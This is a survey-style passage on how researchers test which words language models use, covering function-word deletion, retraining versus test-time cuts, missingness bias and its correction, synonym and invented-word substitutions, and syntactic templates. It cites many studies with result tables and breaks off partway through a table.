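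All these percentages are shares of the gain from extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens, which lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or roughly 0.04 in loss. A cut that removes a third of that gain raises perplexity by a little over 1%. Shuffling removes 84% of it, which raises perplexity by only 3–4%. This small rise and the different kinds of model used help to reconcile the shuffling result with the LSTM study, where shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no visible effect.

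### The same cuts at test time

O'Connor and Andreas also repeated several of these changes without retraining. They trained one more model on intact text, sometimes replacing part of the distant context with padding so that the model would be used to it, and changed the context only at test time. In the mid-range condition, shuffling the words within groups of three, or the order of such groups within sentences, still did little harm. Deleting word classes did much more harm than it had with retraining, even where the retrained models had lost no usable information.

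Keeping only content words therefore improved long-range prediction in one design and damaged it in the other. A researcher who ran only the test-time version might have concluded that distant function words were important to the model. In both studies and both designs, content words mattered more than function words in distant text. The size of the effect is much less certain, and Khandelwal and colleagues' 65% shouldn't be read as the share of information that content words carry.

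### A retrained model is a different model

Matched training measures what a model could learn to do with the remaining words, not what an existing model does with the full text. O'Connor and Andreas set out to learn what information models actually use, but the "can use" in their title describes the measurement better.

Suppose a model has to predict "hospital" after a passage about a nurse who bandaged a patient. A model trained on full text might rely on "nurse" and "patient". A model trained without nouns would have to learn what "bandaged" implies, and might then predict "hospital" almost as well. The small drop in score would show that the nouns were replaceable, but it wouldn't show that the first model didn't use them.

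The difference between a test-time loss and a matched-training loss doesn't measure only unfamiliarity. Retraining gets the model used to broken text, but it also teaches the model new ways to do without the missing words, and either could account for the improvement.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a related objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a given trained model's confidence falls after words are removed, the removal is unambiguously the cause. If the cut text had been familiar to the model, they write, "we would be talking about a different model".

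They still think unfamiliar input is a problem, for another reason. If someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then replaces each word with its mask symbol, the model must still give an answer. It never saw the mask during that training, so its answer depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. A measure of importance based on that answer would partly reflect these accidents of training. By the same reasoning, deleting nouns could lower two models' scores by different amounts even if both had learned to use nouns equally well. Repeating a test-time deletion on several copies trained from different random starting points would show how much this matters.

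The better design depends on the question. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) argues that someone auditing a model in use should test that model unmodified. Matched training is better for finding out what information in a text a certain kind of model could use. But it requires access to the model and enough computing power to train it repeatedly, which rules out most commercial systems. O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs, even with a small model.

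Researchers can ask both questions in one study. Kauf and colleagues, for example, use both arrangements in their comparison with brain scans.

### Getting a model used to gaps

A compromise is to train a single model on both intact text and text with words deleted at random. The model learns to handle missing words in general without learning to compensate for missing nouns in particular. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with the same label but only a random 5–50% of its tokens. The models became much more robust to missing words, and their accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

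*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to judge tools meant to identify the important parts of an input. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then test it with no larger a share removed than in fine-tuning. They mask at random partly because of a weakness in an earlier method called ROAR, which removes whatever a tool marks as important and retrains the model on the result. In ROAR, the positions of the missing parts can reveal the answer. If a tool always marked words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, the retrained model could classify reviews from the gaps alone.

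This danger is smaller with word classes, because a tagger labels words without access to the answers. Masked nouns still show the number and position of the nouns, but the original text also contained that information.

Training with random deletions only partly matches a test that deletes a whole word class. An average MultiNLI pair has about eight nouns. If training removes each word with a probability of one half, all eight nouns disappear together in only one case in 256, along with many other words. A text missing only its nouns would therefore still be unfamiliar to the model. A researcher could get a closer match by removing a randomly chosen word class from each training text, but the model would then also learn to compensate for missing nouns.

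### When a model falls back on one answer

Unfamiliar input can also push a model towards one answer, regardless of the content. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, it classified the scan as healthy, although the tumour was still visible.

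The language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on input without nouns shifted in the same way. GPT-4o's most common answer on MultiNLI rose from 38% to 65% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 28.2 points, or 20.9 after the correction for each label's average score. About a quarter of the apparent damage therefore came from a general preference for one label. On RTE, the correction reduced Qwen3.8-27B's drop in accuracy from 35.7 to 25.3 points.

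The correction doesn't always shrink the drop in score. On the first round of ANLI, Qwen's score fell by about 32 points without the correction and 33 with it. A constant preference for one answer can't explain that drop, though subtler effects of unfamiliar text might.

Sridhar and colleagues use a more flexible correction. They leave the model unchanged and transform its output scores:

corrected scores = W × original scores + b

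Here b raises or lowers each answer's score, and W is a grid of numbers that lets each corrected score depend on all the original ones. Both are chosen so that the model's answers on inputs with deleted words match its answers on the intact inputs as closely as possible. In a task with three labels, W and b contain only 12 numbers in total.

They tried this on images, tables of medical data and two sets of medical exam questions. For the questions, they replaced up to 90% of the words with a placeholder and gave the result to Llama-3.1-8B. The correction often reduced the shift towards one answer at least as much as retraining on cut inputs did, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

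Accuracy is more useful for a deletion test than the paper's main measure, which only compares how often each answer appears before and after the cut. A model could score well on that measure and still give the wrong answers. The correction uses only the scores, not the text, so it can't restore a missing word. If accuracy rises after the correction, the scores must already have contained evidence that the shift obscured. If it doesn't rise, the information may be lost, or the model may have a deeper failure to process the broken text.

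A word-class test would probably need a separate correction for each class. Sridhar and colleagues got better results with a separate correction for each amount of deletion than with a single correction for all amounts. The method also needs the model's output scores, which some commercial systems don't provide.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether examples of cut text in the prompt could substitute for matched training. They gave two OLMo 3 models five solved examples, either intact or without nouns. On MultiNLI pairs without nouns, the larger model kept 72% of its above-chance performance with either kind of example and 70% with no examples. Over six test sets, results with the two kinds never differed by more than six points, and neither kind was consistently better. Unfamiliarity may not have been the main problem for these models, but five examples may also be too few to teach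 them anything about cut text.

### Filling the gaps with other words

A researcher can also try to make the cut text less strange instead of changing the model. Basu and Chakraborty compare plain deletion with filling each gap with words from other texts in the same dataset, after screening out words that would give away the answer. They used both methods to check whether the words a model appears to focus on are the important ones. They kept only the top 20% of tokens and counted how often these preserved the model's answer better than random sets of the same size.

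Switching between the two methods changed whether the result counted as positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. For Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, the chosen words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the rest, but only 42.6% of the time when they filled the gaps. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the figures were nearly the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

A study that finds nouns more important than an equal number of random words could be just as sensitive to the choice between deleting and replacing words, so it should try both. If the results agree, they are less likely to come from how one method alters the text, but a disagreement doesn't show which method is right. Replacing words keeps the text at its original length, but the result still isn't normal English, and the new words can mislead the model. Khandelwal and colleagues saw signs of this when the next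 word had already appeared within the last 50 tokens. Deleting the earlier occurrence raised perplexity by almost 9%, while replacing it with something else raised perplexity by up to 14%.

### Comparing models on the same cut text

Researchers can also keep the text with deleted words the same and vary the model's training. Yang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on normal English and on several altered forms, then deleted the function words from the test sentences. None of these models had trained on text without function words, so the test was unfamiliar to all of them. The model trained on normal English lost the most accuracy. The models that lost the least had trained on two altered forms that broke the link between function words and the phrases they normally introduce.

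Unfamiliar input alone doesn't readily explain that pattern. The models trained on normal English seem to have relied more on function words, presumably because those words had been more informative in training. Their scores also had further to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing, since they scored 72.7% on intact test sentences, compared with 67.0% for models trained with the function words shuffled.

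Yang and colleagues also tried matched training, in which models that never saw a function word in training or testing scored 60.7%. The drop in score remained even though these models had trained only on such text, whereas O'Connor and Andreas's models did better without distant function words. The difference is probably due to the task. Yang and colleagues' models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the missing words came from those same sentences rather than from text hundreds of tokens earlier.

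## Does removing function words remove syntax?

The drop that Yang and colleagues measured fits the common assumption that function words provide a sentence's syntax and content words provide its meaning. If that were true, a researcher could remove either syntax or meaning by choosing which words to delete. In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) built two sets of models on this idea and then checked how well it had worked.

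### Content words only, or labels only

They wanted to compare the models with brain scans of 51 people who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. One set would learn only about meaning and the other only about grammar. To train them, Pasquiou and colleagues made two altered copies of a large collection of English novels. One copy kept only the content words. The other replaced every word and punctuation mark with a label that combined its part of speech, its inflection and the number of phrases that end there. Here is their example sentence, with the labels shortened to parts of speech:

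| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| Intact | The sixth planet was ten times larger |
| Content words | sixth planet ten times larger |
| Labels | DET ADJ NOUN VERB NOUN NOUN ADJ |

They trained two kinds of model on each copy, GloVe and a small version of GPT-2. GloVe gives each word a single vector (a list of numbers) that reflects which words tend to occur near it. GPT-2's vector for a word also depends on the words before it. Word order is part of English syntax, so for the content-word copy they removed GPT-2's usual record of each word's position and let it use only the distance between words. Some information about order probably remained, since GPT-2 uses only earlier words as context.

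To find out what the models had learned, they trained simple classifiers to recover two things from each word's vector: its full grammatical label, and its meaning category in WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. These are the approximate scores:

| Training text | Grammatical label recovered | Meaning category recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75% | 75% |
| Content words | 45% | Over 80% |
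| Labels | Over 95% | 25% |
| Chance | 16% | 16% |

The two highest scores aren't surprising. The label models, for instance, were given the labels that the classifier had to recover. The 45% and 25% scores show that each copy still contained some of what it was supposed to lack. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that this is because both copies contain features such as gender and number. "Times" is plural with or without function words around it. Many content words also have one usual part of speech, so a model can learn that "planet" is a noun without seeing "the planet".

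The 45% is easy to over-interpret. In the journal version, Pasquiou and colleagues point out that they scored the content-word models only on content words, which raises the score a classifier could get by chance. Recovering a word's label is also different from recovering the structure of a sentence. A classifier might identify "chef" and "onion" as singular nouns from their vectors even if the vectors don't encode which one did the chopping.

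Deleting function words also removed some meaning. Pasquiou and colleagues acknowledge that "A or B" and "A and B" become identical once both conjunctions are gone, and that deleting pronouns removes the subjects or objects of some verbs. They wanted to keep this kind of meaning while removing the grammar, but didn't know how. The loss affects one of their main results, that GPT-2 trained on intact text predicted the brain scans better than the content-word and label models combined. This could mean that the brain combines syntax and meaning in a way that neither model captures alone, but they concede that the meaning lost with words like "or" may explain part of the gap.

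Deletion can turn one grammatical structure into another. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentences "The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describe opposite events. If a researcher counts auxiliaries as function words, both become "author saved lawyer". The shortened passive now has the syntax of an active sentence, with the author doing the saving. As with a deleted "not", a model that reads the new sentence correctly will be marked wrong.

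### What a model learns without function words

Yang and colleagues asked what function words contribute when a model learns grammar. Function words are frequent, and they tend to predict what kind of phrase is coming and to appear at its edge. Across the languages surveyed, a median of 95% of function words were at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words.

Their GPT-2 Small models trained on about 76 million words, either intact or altered to disrupt these properties. For comparison, they also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it. This table gives the percentage of BLiMP pairs on which each model preferred the grammatical sentence:

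| Change to the function words | GPT-2 | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 55.5 |
| Use one word for each class | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Replace each word with one of ten invented words | 69.7 | 52.8 |
| Move each word next to the word it depends on | 69.7 | 54.5 |
| Choose each word according to the word that follows | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Shuffle them among their positions | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Delete them | 60.7 | 54.1 |

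In the fourth row, "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" becomes "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden". This version hurt GPT-2 less than the shuffled version, which breaks the link between a function word and its type of phrase.

Guessing would score 50%, so deletion removed 12.0 of the 22.7 points above chance, or 53%. Shuffling lowered the score by 5.7 points, even though every position still held a function word. Deleting the words lowered it by another 6.3 points. Roughly half of the loss therefore came from removing information about which function word was present, and the other half from removing any sign that there was one.

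The model trained without function words learned its altered version of English well. In a seven-way test, it identified text from that version 97% of the time. It also did better on BLiMP than any of the 5-gram models, which suggests that it had learned some syntax from word order, word endings and content words.

The overall score hides large differences between types of test:

| What the pair tests | Natural English | Without function words |
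|---|---|---|
| Agreement of words like "himself" | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| What a pronoun can refer to | 73.9 | 64.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 68.5 | 54.0 |
| Links between question words and gaps | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| Irregular verb forms | 89.7 | 59.1 |

Choosing between "himself" and "herself" depends mostly on a noun or name that remains after deletion, so the unchanged score makes sense. Another pair contrasts "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" with the same sentence ending in "himself". Deletion reduces the first to "brian thought rebecca criticizing him", and a person could still see that "him" is the better ending.

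The collapse on irregular verbs probably has a different cause. Normal English allows "she broke the vase" but not "she broken the vase". But deleting the auxiliary and determiner from "she has broken the vase" leaves "she broken vase", so the altered training text contains many such sentences, and a model that accepts them has correctly learned the language of that text. Removing pairs that had become identical doesn't catch pairs in which both sentences have become acceptable.

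The score on question words is also odd, because it is below 50%. Random choice would score about 50%, so something must have biased the model towards the wrong sentence. Sentence length is one possibility. "That" is on the list of deleted words and "what" isn't, so if one sentence in a pair has "that" where the other has "what", only the first gets shorter, and shorter sentences tend to have higher probabilities.

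Some of the 12-point drop therefore reflects changes to the test. But the drop may also understate how much function words matter, because the researchers excluded 13 BLiMP categories that depended on a function word. Eight of these were about agreement between determiners and nouns. The remaining pairs measure only how much function words help with the rest of the grammar.

### Why deletion hurt more than masking

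When Yang and colleagues altered only the test sentences, deleting function words hurt performance more overall than masking them with empty placeholders. They take this as evidence that the positions of function words are useful even when the model can't tell which words they are.

It's easy to see why. With its function words masked, their example sentence looks something like this:

___ dog ___ happily chasing ___ dog ___ ___ garden

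A reader can guess that the first gap is a determiner, the second is probably "is" or "was", and the last two are a preposition and a determiner. If the words are deleted without leaving gaps, the sentence becomes "dog happily chasing dog garden", and "dog garden" could mean a garden for dogs.

Unfamiliar input may also contribute, since a model trained on ordinary English would rarely have seen "dog" directly before "garden". But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when models had trained on their own kind of altered text. Those trained with shuffled function words, which kept a word in each position, scored 6.3 points higher than those trained with function words deleted.

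The masking results are less reliable than the deletion results because they varied more between training runs. The model trained with ten invented words for each function word had the largest average drop under masking, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. With only three runs per condition, one unusual run can greatly affect the results.

### When the words already give the answer

Sometimes a sentence's content words are enough to show who did what, without its grammar. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took the subject, verb and object from clauses in ordinary text and removed endings that could identify the subject. They showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, and asked which noun was doing the action. One practice item was "chewed bone dog". The procedure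 removes much more grammar than deleting function words does, because it also removes word order. English speakers still chose correctly about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%.

A neural network did about as well on similar word triples from 30 languages, with a median accuracy of 87%. The researchers couldn't remove word endings in that experiment. Accuracy averaged 89% in languages that mark nouns for case (a change of form that shows a noun's role, as in "he" and "him") and 82% in those that don't.

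Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is needed to identify the doer in at most 10–15% of clauses. That seems too low for these clauses, because people choosing between two nouns will be right half the time when they have no idea. If the words settled 78% of clauses and people guessed on the rest, they would still score 89%:

0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89

The true share could therefore be more than a fifth, although some wrong answers may have come from people who weren't paying attention. In the first English experiment, only 71% of the clauses had accuracy above 90%.

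However, the experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the English clauses collected. Many pronouns show their role by their form, as "I" and "them" do. Counting these, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses with a subject and an object. In Russian, where most nouns also have case endings, the estimate is 98%. These figures cover only who did what to whom. Working out which noun a prepositional phrase describes, or how the clauses of a long sentence fit together, could depend much more on grammar.

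This redundancy limits how much any deletion test can show. Suppose a benchmark asks who did the action in clauses like those in the English experiment. A model that uses only the words could score 89%. A model that knows the grammar perfectly would score 100% on the intact text, and if a researcher could remove all the grammar, it could still score 89% from the words, a drop of only 11 points. Deleting function words should lower the score even less, since word order still gives the right answer for most active sentences. A model could therefore drop only two or three points and still know syntax very well.

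The redundancy also varies by task. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, scrambled sentences and measured how much information each scrambled version gave about the original. On the film-review task SST-2, models almost always gave the same answer before and after scrambling. On the entailment task RTE, agreement was close to random when the scrambled text gave little information about the original. A researcher who used only SST-2 might wrongly conclude that the models ignore word order.

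### Sentences where the words mislead

A better test for syntax uses sentences in which the words suggest the wrong answer. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) did this with BERT and GPT-2 in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, to tell whether a noun was the subject or the object of its clause. They tested the probes separately on nouns in expected roles, such as "chef" as a subject, and nouns in unexpected roles.

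When a noun had its expected role, the probes were accurate from the first layer onwards. When its role was unexpected, the early layers mostly reflected what was typical of the word, and the correct role emerged only in later layers. Most nouns in ordinary text have their expected role, so average accuracy over all nouns was high at every layer and did not show this change.

Next, they swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, but in the higher layers the probes could still tell whether "onion" was the subject or the object. When they scrambled each sentence so that no word moved more than two places, accuracy fell almost to chance on unexpected roles but stayed high on expected ones. BERT therefore represents syntax that comes from exact word order, although its average scores might suggest that it barely needs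 word order. But a probe can't show that BERT uses this information when it answers a question.

Denning and colleagues found weaker signs of such knowledge. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that has the same meaning and an active version that reverses the roles. People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity between vectors for whole sentences mainly reflected whether the sentences had the same structure. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, tracked who did what to whom in both active and passive sentences. The two studies are compatible, because one examined individual nouns and the other mainly examined whole sentences. A model may encode the roles without giving them much weight in its overall representation of a sentence.

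Neither study deleted function words, but sentences like theirs could improve a deletion test. In a reversible sentence such as "The author was saved by the lawyer", either person could plausibly have saved the other. After deletion, it reads "author saved lawyer". A model that used no syntax would have to guess who did the saving and would score about 50%, while one that relied on word order would nearly always choose the author and score close to zero. A very low score would therefore be evidence that some syntax had survived the deletion and that the model was using it.

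### Languages that put grammar in the endings

Everything so far depends heavily on English, which expresses much of its grammar with separate words. In Russian, "sobaka ukusila koshku" means "the dog bit the cat", and "sobaku ukusila koshka" means "the cat bit the dog". The endings show who did the biting, and neither sentence has a function word to delete. Turkish can express "in our houses" as the single word "evlerimizde", with separate endings for "our" and "in". Yang and colleagues trained models only on English and counted only whole words as function words, which they list as a limitation.

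German sentences can mark case on the determiners alone. "Der Hund beißt den Mann" means "the dog bites the man", and "Den Hund beißt der Mann" means "the man bites the dog". Deleting the determiners removes the case marking and reduces both sentences to "Hund beißt Mann".

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, measured which words in a sentence carry information about features such as case, number and tense, in 42 languages. They trained probes to recover these features from multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa with some words hidden. The training text was altered in the same way as the test text, so unfamiliar input is less of a concern. With no words hidden, accuracy with multilingual BERT averaged 90.4% over 247 tests. Hiding the word whose feature was being predicted lowered it to 75.8%, while hiding the two words on each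 side lowered it only to 86.0%.

Acs and colleagues found that in Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, hiding the words around a noun made almost no difference to identifying its case, because the noun's ending marks it. They contrast this with languages like English, which often use prepositions for the same purpose. They hid neighbouring words of every class, so they didn't test function words specifically. But if hiding all the nearby words barely affects Finnish case, deleting only the function words is unlikely to affect it much more.

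To remove grammar from endings, a researcher has to change words instead of deleting them. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book" and "analyzed" became "analyze". They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and asked two multilingual models to restore it. These are the results for XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa:

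| Language | Words changed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, dictionary forms | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1% | 32.5% | 33.3% | None |
| English | 19% | 30.3% | 21.8% | 28% |
| Spanish | 35% | 33.8% | 18.1% | 47% |
| German | 34% | 33.8% | 15.0% | 56% |
| Russian | 56% | 29.3% | 12.6% | 57% |

Chinese words hardly change form, so there was almost nothing to remove. The larger losses in German and Russian suggest that endings matter more there, but part of the Russian loss may come from changing more of the text. The proportional loss in English was half that in Russian, with only about a third as many words changed. The task also changed slightly, because the model had to restore the dictionary form of the hidden word, which is often not the form that would normally appear there.

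Feldman and colleagues also scrambled only the content words, leaving the function words in place. XLM-R lost 42–54% of its accuracy, depending on the language, although only 16–27% of the words had moved. Keeping function words in place therefore doesn't preserve enough syntax for the model to fill the gap well, though some of the loss may again come from the strangeness of the text.

Deleting function words removes more of the grammar in some languages than in others, so a comparison between languages that ignores this difference is misleading. If the deletion lowered a model's score by 12 points in English and by 3 in Finnish, the model might still rely on grammar equally in both, because Finnish word endings preserve more of the grammar. Reducing the words to their dictionary forms as well would make the comparison fairer, but it would also remove some meaning, such as whether an event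 has already happened or how many people took part.

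## How can word meaning be told apart from word identity?

Deletion can't separate a word's meaning from its identity, because it removes both. If deleting "couch" makes a model do worse on SNLI, the model may have used the word's meaning, or it may have relied on the word's association with the contradiction label.

Replacing a word can separate its meaning from its identity. If a model treats "sofa" the same way as "couch", it isn't relying on that exact word. If it also treats "spoon" the same way, it probably isn't relying on the meaning either, and may need only a noun in that position.

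### What each substitution preserves

This table applies seven changes to "The sick child closed the big door":

| Change | Result | Particular words | Word meanings | Sequence of word classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The ill kid shut the large door | Mostly new | Roughly kept | Kept |
| Antonyms | The healthy adult opened the small door | Mostly new | Topic kept, claim changed | Kept |
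| Random words of the same class | The green idea painted the late spoon | Content words new | Replaced by unrelated ones | Kept |
| Invented words | The vonk drimble tasped the flen grobe | Content words new | Removed, unless context reveals them | Kept, through endings and function words |
| Paraphrase | The big door was closed by the sick child | Many kept | Kept | Changed |
| Scrambling | door the closed sick big the child | Kept | Kept | Broken |
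| Tags | DET ADJ NOUN VERB DET ADJ NOUN | Removed | Mostly removed | Kept |

Two subtractions then give a rough separation:

effect of word identity = score with original words − score with synonyms

effect of word meaning = score with synonyms − score with random words of the same class

Both versions in the second line have new content words in the same sequence of classes, so they differ mainly in whether the new words preserve the meaning. Random words also make the text odder, which could explain some of the second difference.

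The first difference also has a weakness, because models give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so a shortcut learned from "couch" may also work for "sofa". If a model's score does not drop when synonyms replace the original words, the model does not depend on one exact string, but it may still be using a bad cue, such as "furniture suggests contradiction".

A random replacement may also be much rarer than the original word. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) avoids this by choosing replacements of about the same frequency. The researchers studied how models learn words by altering the training text. For nouns, they replaced the verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the same sentence with others of the same class, which preserves the grammar around a noun but breaks its links with particular neighbouring words. The models relied more on those neighbours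 than on syntax when learning nouns, whereas syntax played an important part in learning verbs. Same-class substitution may therefore disrupt a model's grasp of nouns and verbs to different degrees, even with the same number of replacements.

Another way to control frequency is to shuffle the words already in the text. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tags a batch of text with spaCy's fine-grained tags, then shuffles the content words within each tag. The batch keeps exactly the same words. If it comes from a single document, a model could still detect the topic, such as football, from those words. The paper calls the result "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, but most researchers use that name for text with invented words.

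Another method is to leave sentences unaltered and collect many that share one sequence of part-of-speech tags. The dataset in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) has 2,098 sentences that fit 96 such sequences. Averaging a model's vectors for the sentences in one group should cancel out much of what is particular to their words and leave what they have in common, including their length as well as their grammar.

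### Nonsense made of real words

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test LSTMs in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They took sentences where a word must agree in number with an earlier one, then replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Here, a model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

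They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence, using words from grammatically labeled texts. To avoid ambiguous words, they excluded any form that had a different part of speech more than 10% of the time, which also removes many of the words that confuse taggers.

| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense sentences | Always choosing the more common form, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
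| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 42.5% |
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 54.1% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 54.0% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |

The LSTMs still did much better than the simple frequency rule on nonsense sentences, so they had learned something about agreement that didn't depend on familiar combinations of words. In an ordinary sentence like "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, but nonsense sentences remove that clue.

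The average drop of seven points in English is less informative than it looks, because it combines a large loss on one type of sentence with a large gain on another. There were only 41 original sentences across the two types. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense versions. When two verbs shared a subject, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score on the original sentences with two verbs to ambiguous cases, such as "if you have any questions or need", where "need" could be a noun or a verb.

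A replacement word can also break the grammar even when its word class and inflection match the original's. "Present" takes an object and "stay" normally doesn't, so "It stays the shuttle" is ungrammatical as well as meaningless. A fall in accuracy on such sentences could come from lost meaning, broken grammar or both.

### Invented words

Invented words should have no meaning, unlike random real words, which introduce the wrong ones. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test using invented words. With English words, models handled grammars based on sentence structure better than artificial ones based on a word's position. With invented words, the gap was smaller but persisted in every model, so the models' advantage on natural kinds of grammar depends only partly on familiar vocabulary.

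Some grammatical knowledge seems to belong to individual words. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child", and the same goes for "afraid" and "alive". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models avoided putting familiar adjectives of this type before the noun. With invented ones, they showed no preference or favoured the wrong pattern. The models may have learned the restriction word by word, or, as the researchers note, they may have failed to recognise that the invented words belonged to the same group as "asleep".

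Models can sometimes infer the meaning of an invented word, although both tests assume that it has no meaning for them. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced the content words in 150 passages of speech, screenplays and fiction with invented words, keeping the original endings, function words, numerals and punctuation. For example, "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". They asked GPT-5.1 to translate the passages into normal English and measured how similar the translations were to the originals.

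The average similarity was 0.59, versus 0.43 between the translation and a random passage of the same genre. A few translations were close to perfect, including one of a student essay that no model could have seen in training, which scored 0.92. The measure is crude in the middle of its range. Lupyan and Yang found that a translation there with the right gist and wrong details could score the same as one with some right details and the wrong gist.

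They then removed other clues:

| Version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content word becomes "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Invented words | 0.589 |
| Invented words, less punctuation | 0.560 |
| Auxiliaries also replaced | 0.558 |
| Auxiliaries and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Invented words, lower case, no numerals | 0.476 |

In the standard version, each invented word always stood for the same original word, so a model could track it through the passage. Replacing every invented word with "BLANK" removed that clue, but the average stayed the same. Most of the recoverable meaning apparently came from the context, including function words and word endings.

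The biggest drop came from removing capital letters and numerals, which people don't usually mean by grammar. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, show how such details help. They disguised a sports report on the day it appeared but left its numbers, so one phrase read "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards and recognized that the report was about American football, though it named the wrong teams. OpenAI's o3 got the gist of another text, about whether a Dutch bacon product is safe to eat raw, but got many details wrong. After they restored the word "Netherlands", the only substantive error in the translation was beef instead of pork.

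An invented-word test on a strong model therefore removes word identity more reliably than it removes meaning. The problem is greatest for models that reason before they answer. Lupyan and Yang report that only these models succeeded at the task, while other instruction-trained models did badly and base models, which have had no such training, couldn't do it at all. A long passage also helps a model recover the meaning more than a single sentence does, because each clue narrows down what the others could mean.

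Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it for an answer. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how much each model's internal vectors differed between every pair of texts, then correlated these differences with another model's. Agreement between models was highest for natural sentences and stayed at about 0.48 even when one word in each sentence was invented. It was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences whose content words were all invented, and 0.31 for lists of invented words.

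Compared with the lists of invented words, real words alone raised agreement by 0.07 and sentence structure alone raised it by 0.03. Having both raised it by about 0.17 or more, well above the 0.10 expected from adding the two effects. Meaning and structure seem to reinforce each other, so the total increase can't be split into a separate share for each. The lists of invented words had neither, but agreement on them was still 0.31, which suggests that models agree partly because of superficial features such as spelling or length.

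The most direct evidence on word identity comes from comparing paraphrases with scrambled sentences. One model received the original sentences and the other an altered version. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. In the later layer used for the main results, agreement was 0.44 with paraphrases and 0.22 with scrambled sentences, compared with 0.47 for intact ones. Early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present, while later layers seem to depend more on what the sentence means. However, these figures measure similarity between models, not how they answer questions.

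### Do models answer from the tag sequence?

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of part-of-speech tags, with subject areas. If most geography questions in the training data share a template, a model might learn to answer any question that fits the template with a place name, regardless of what the words mean.

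The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact pairs two things, such as Paris and France, under a relation such as country, occupation or genre. Each relation had its own template, deliberately worded so that the prompt indicated only that the two things were connected. Given a prompt about Paris, the model had to supply "France".

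The test used five versions of each prompt. In-domain prompts used the template that the model had learned for that relation, and cross-domain prompts used the template of a relation from another subject area. This table gives the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model after instruction training and fine-tuning, with in-domain examples:

| Version | Example | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
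| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.93 | 0.42 |
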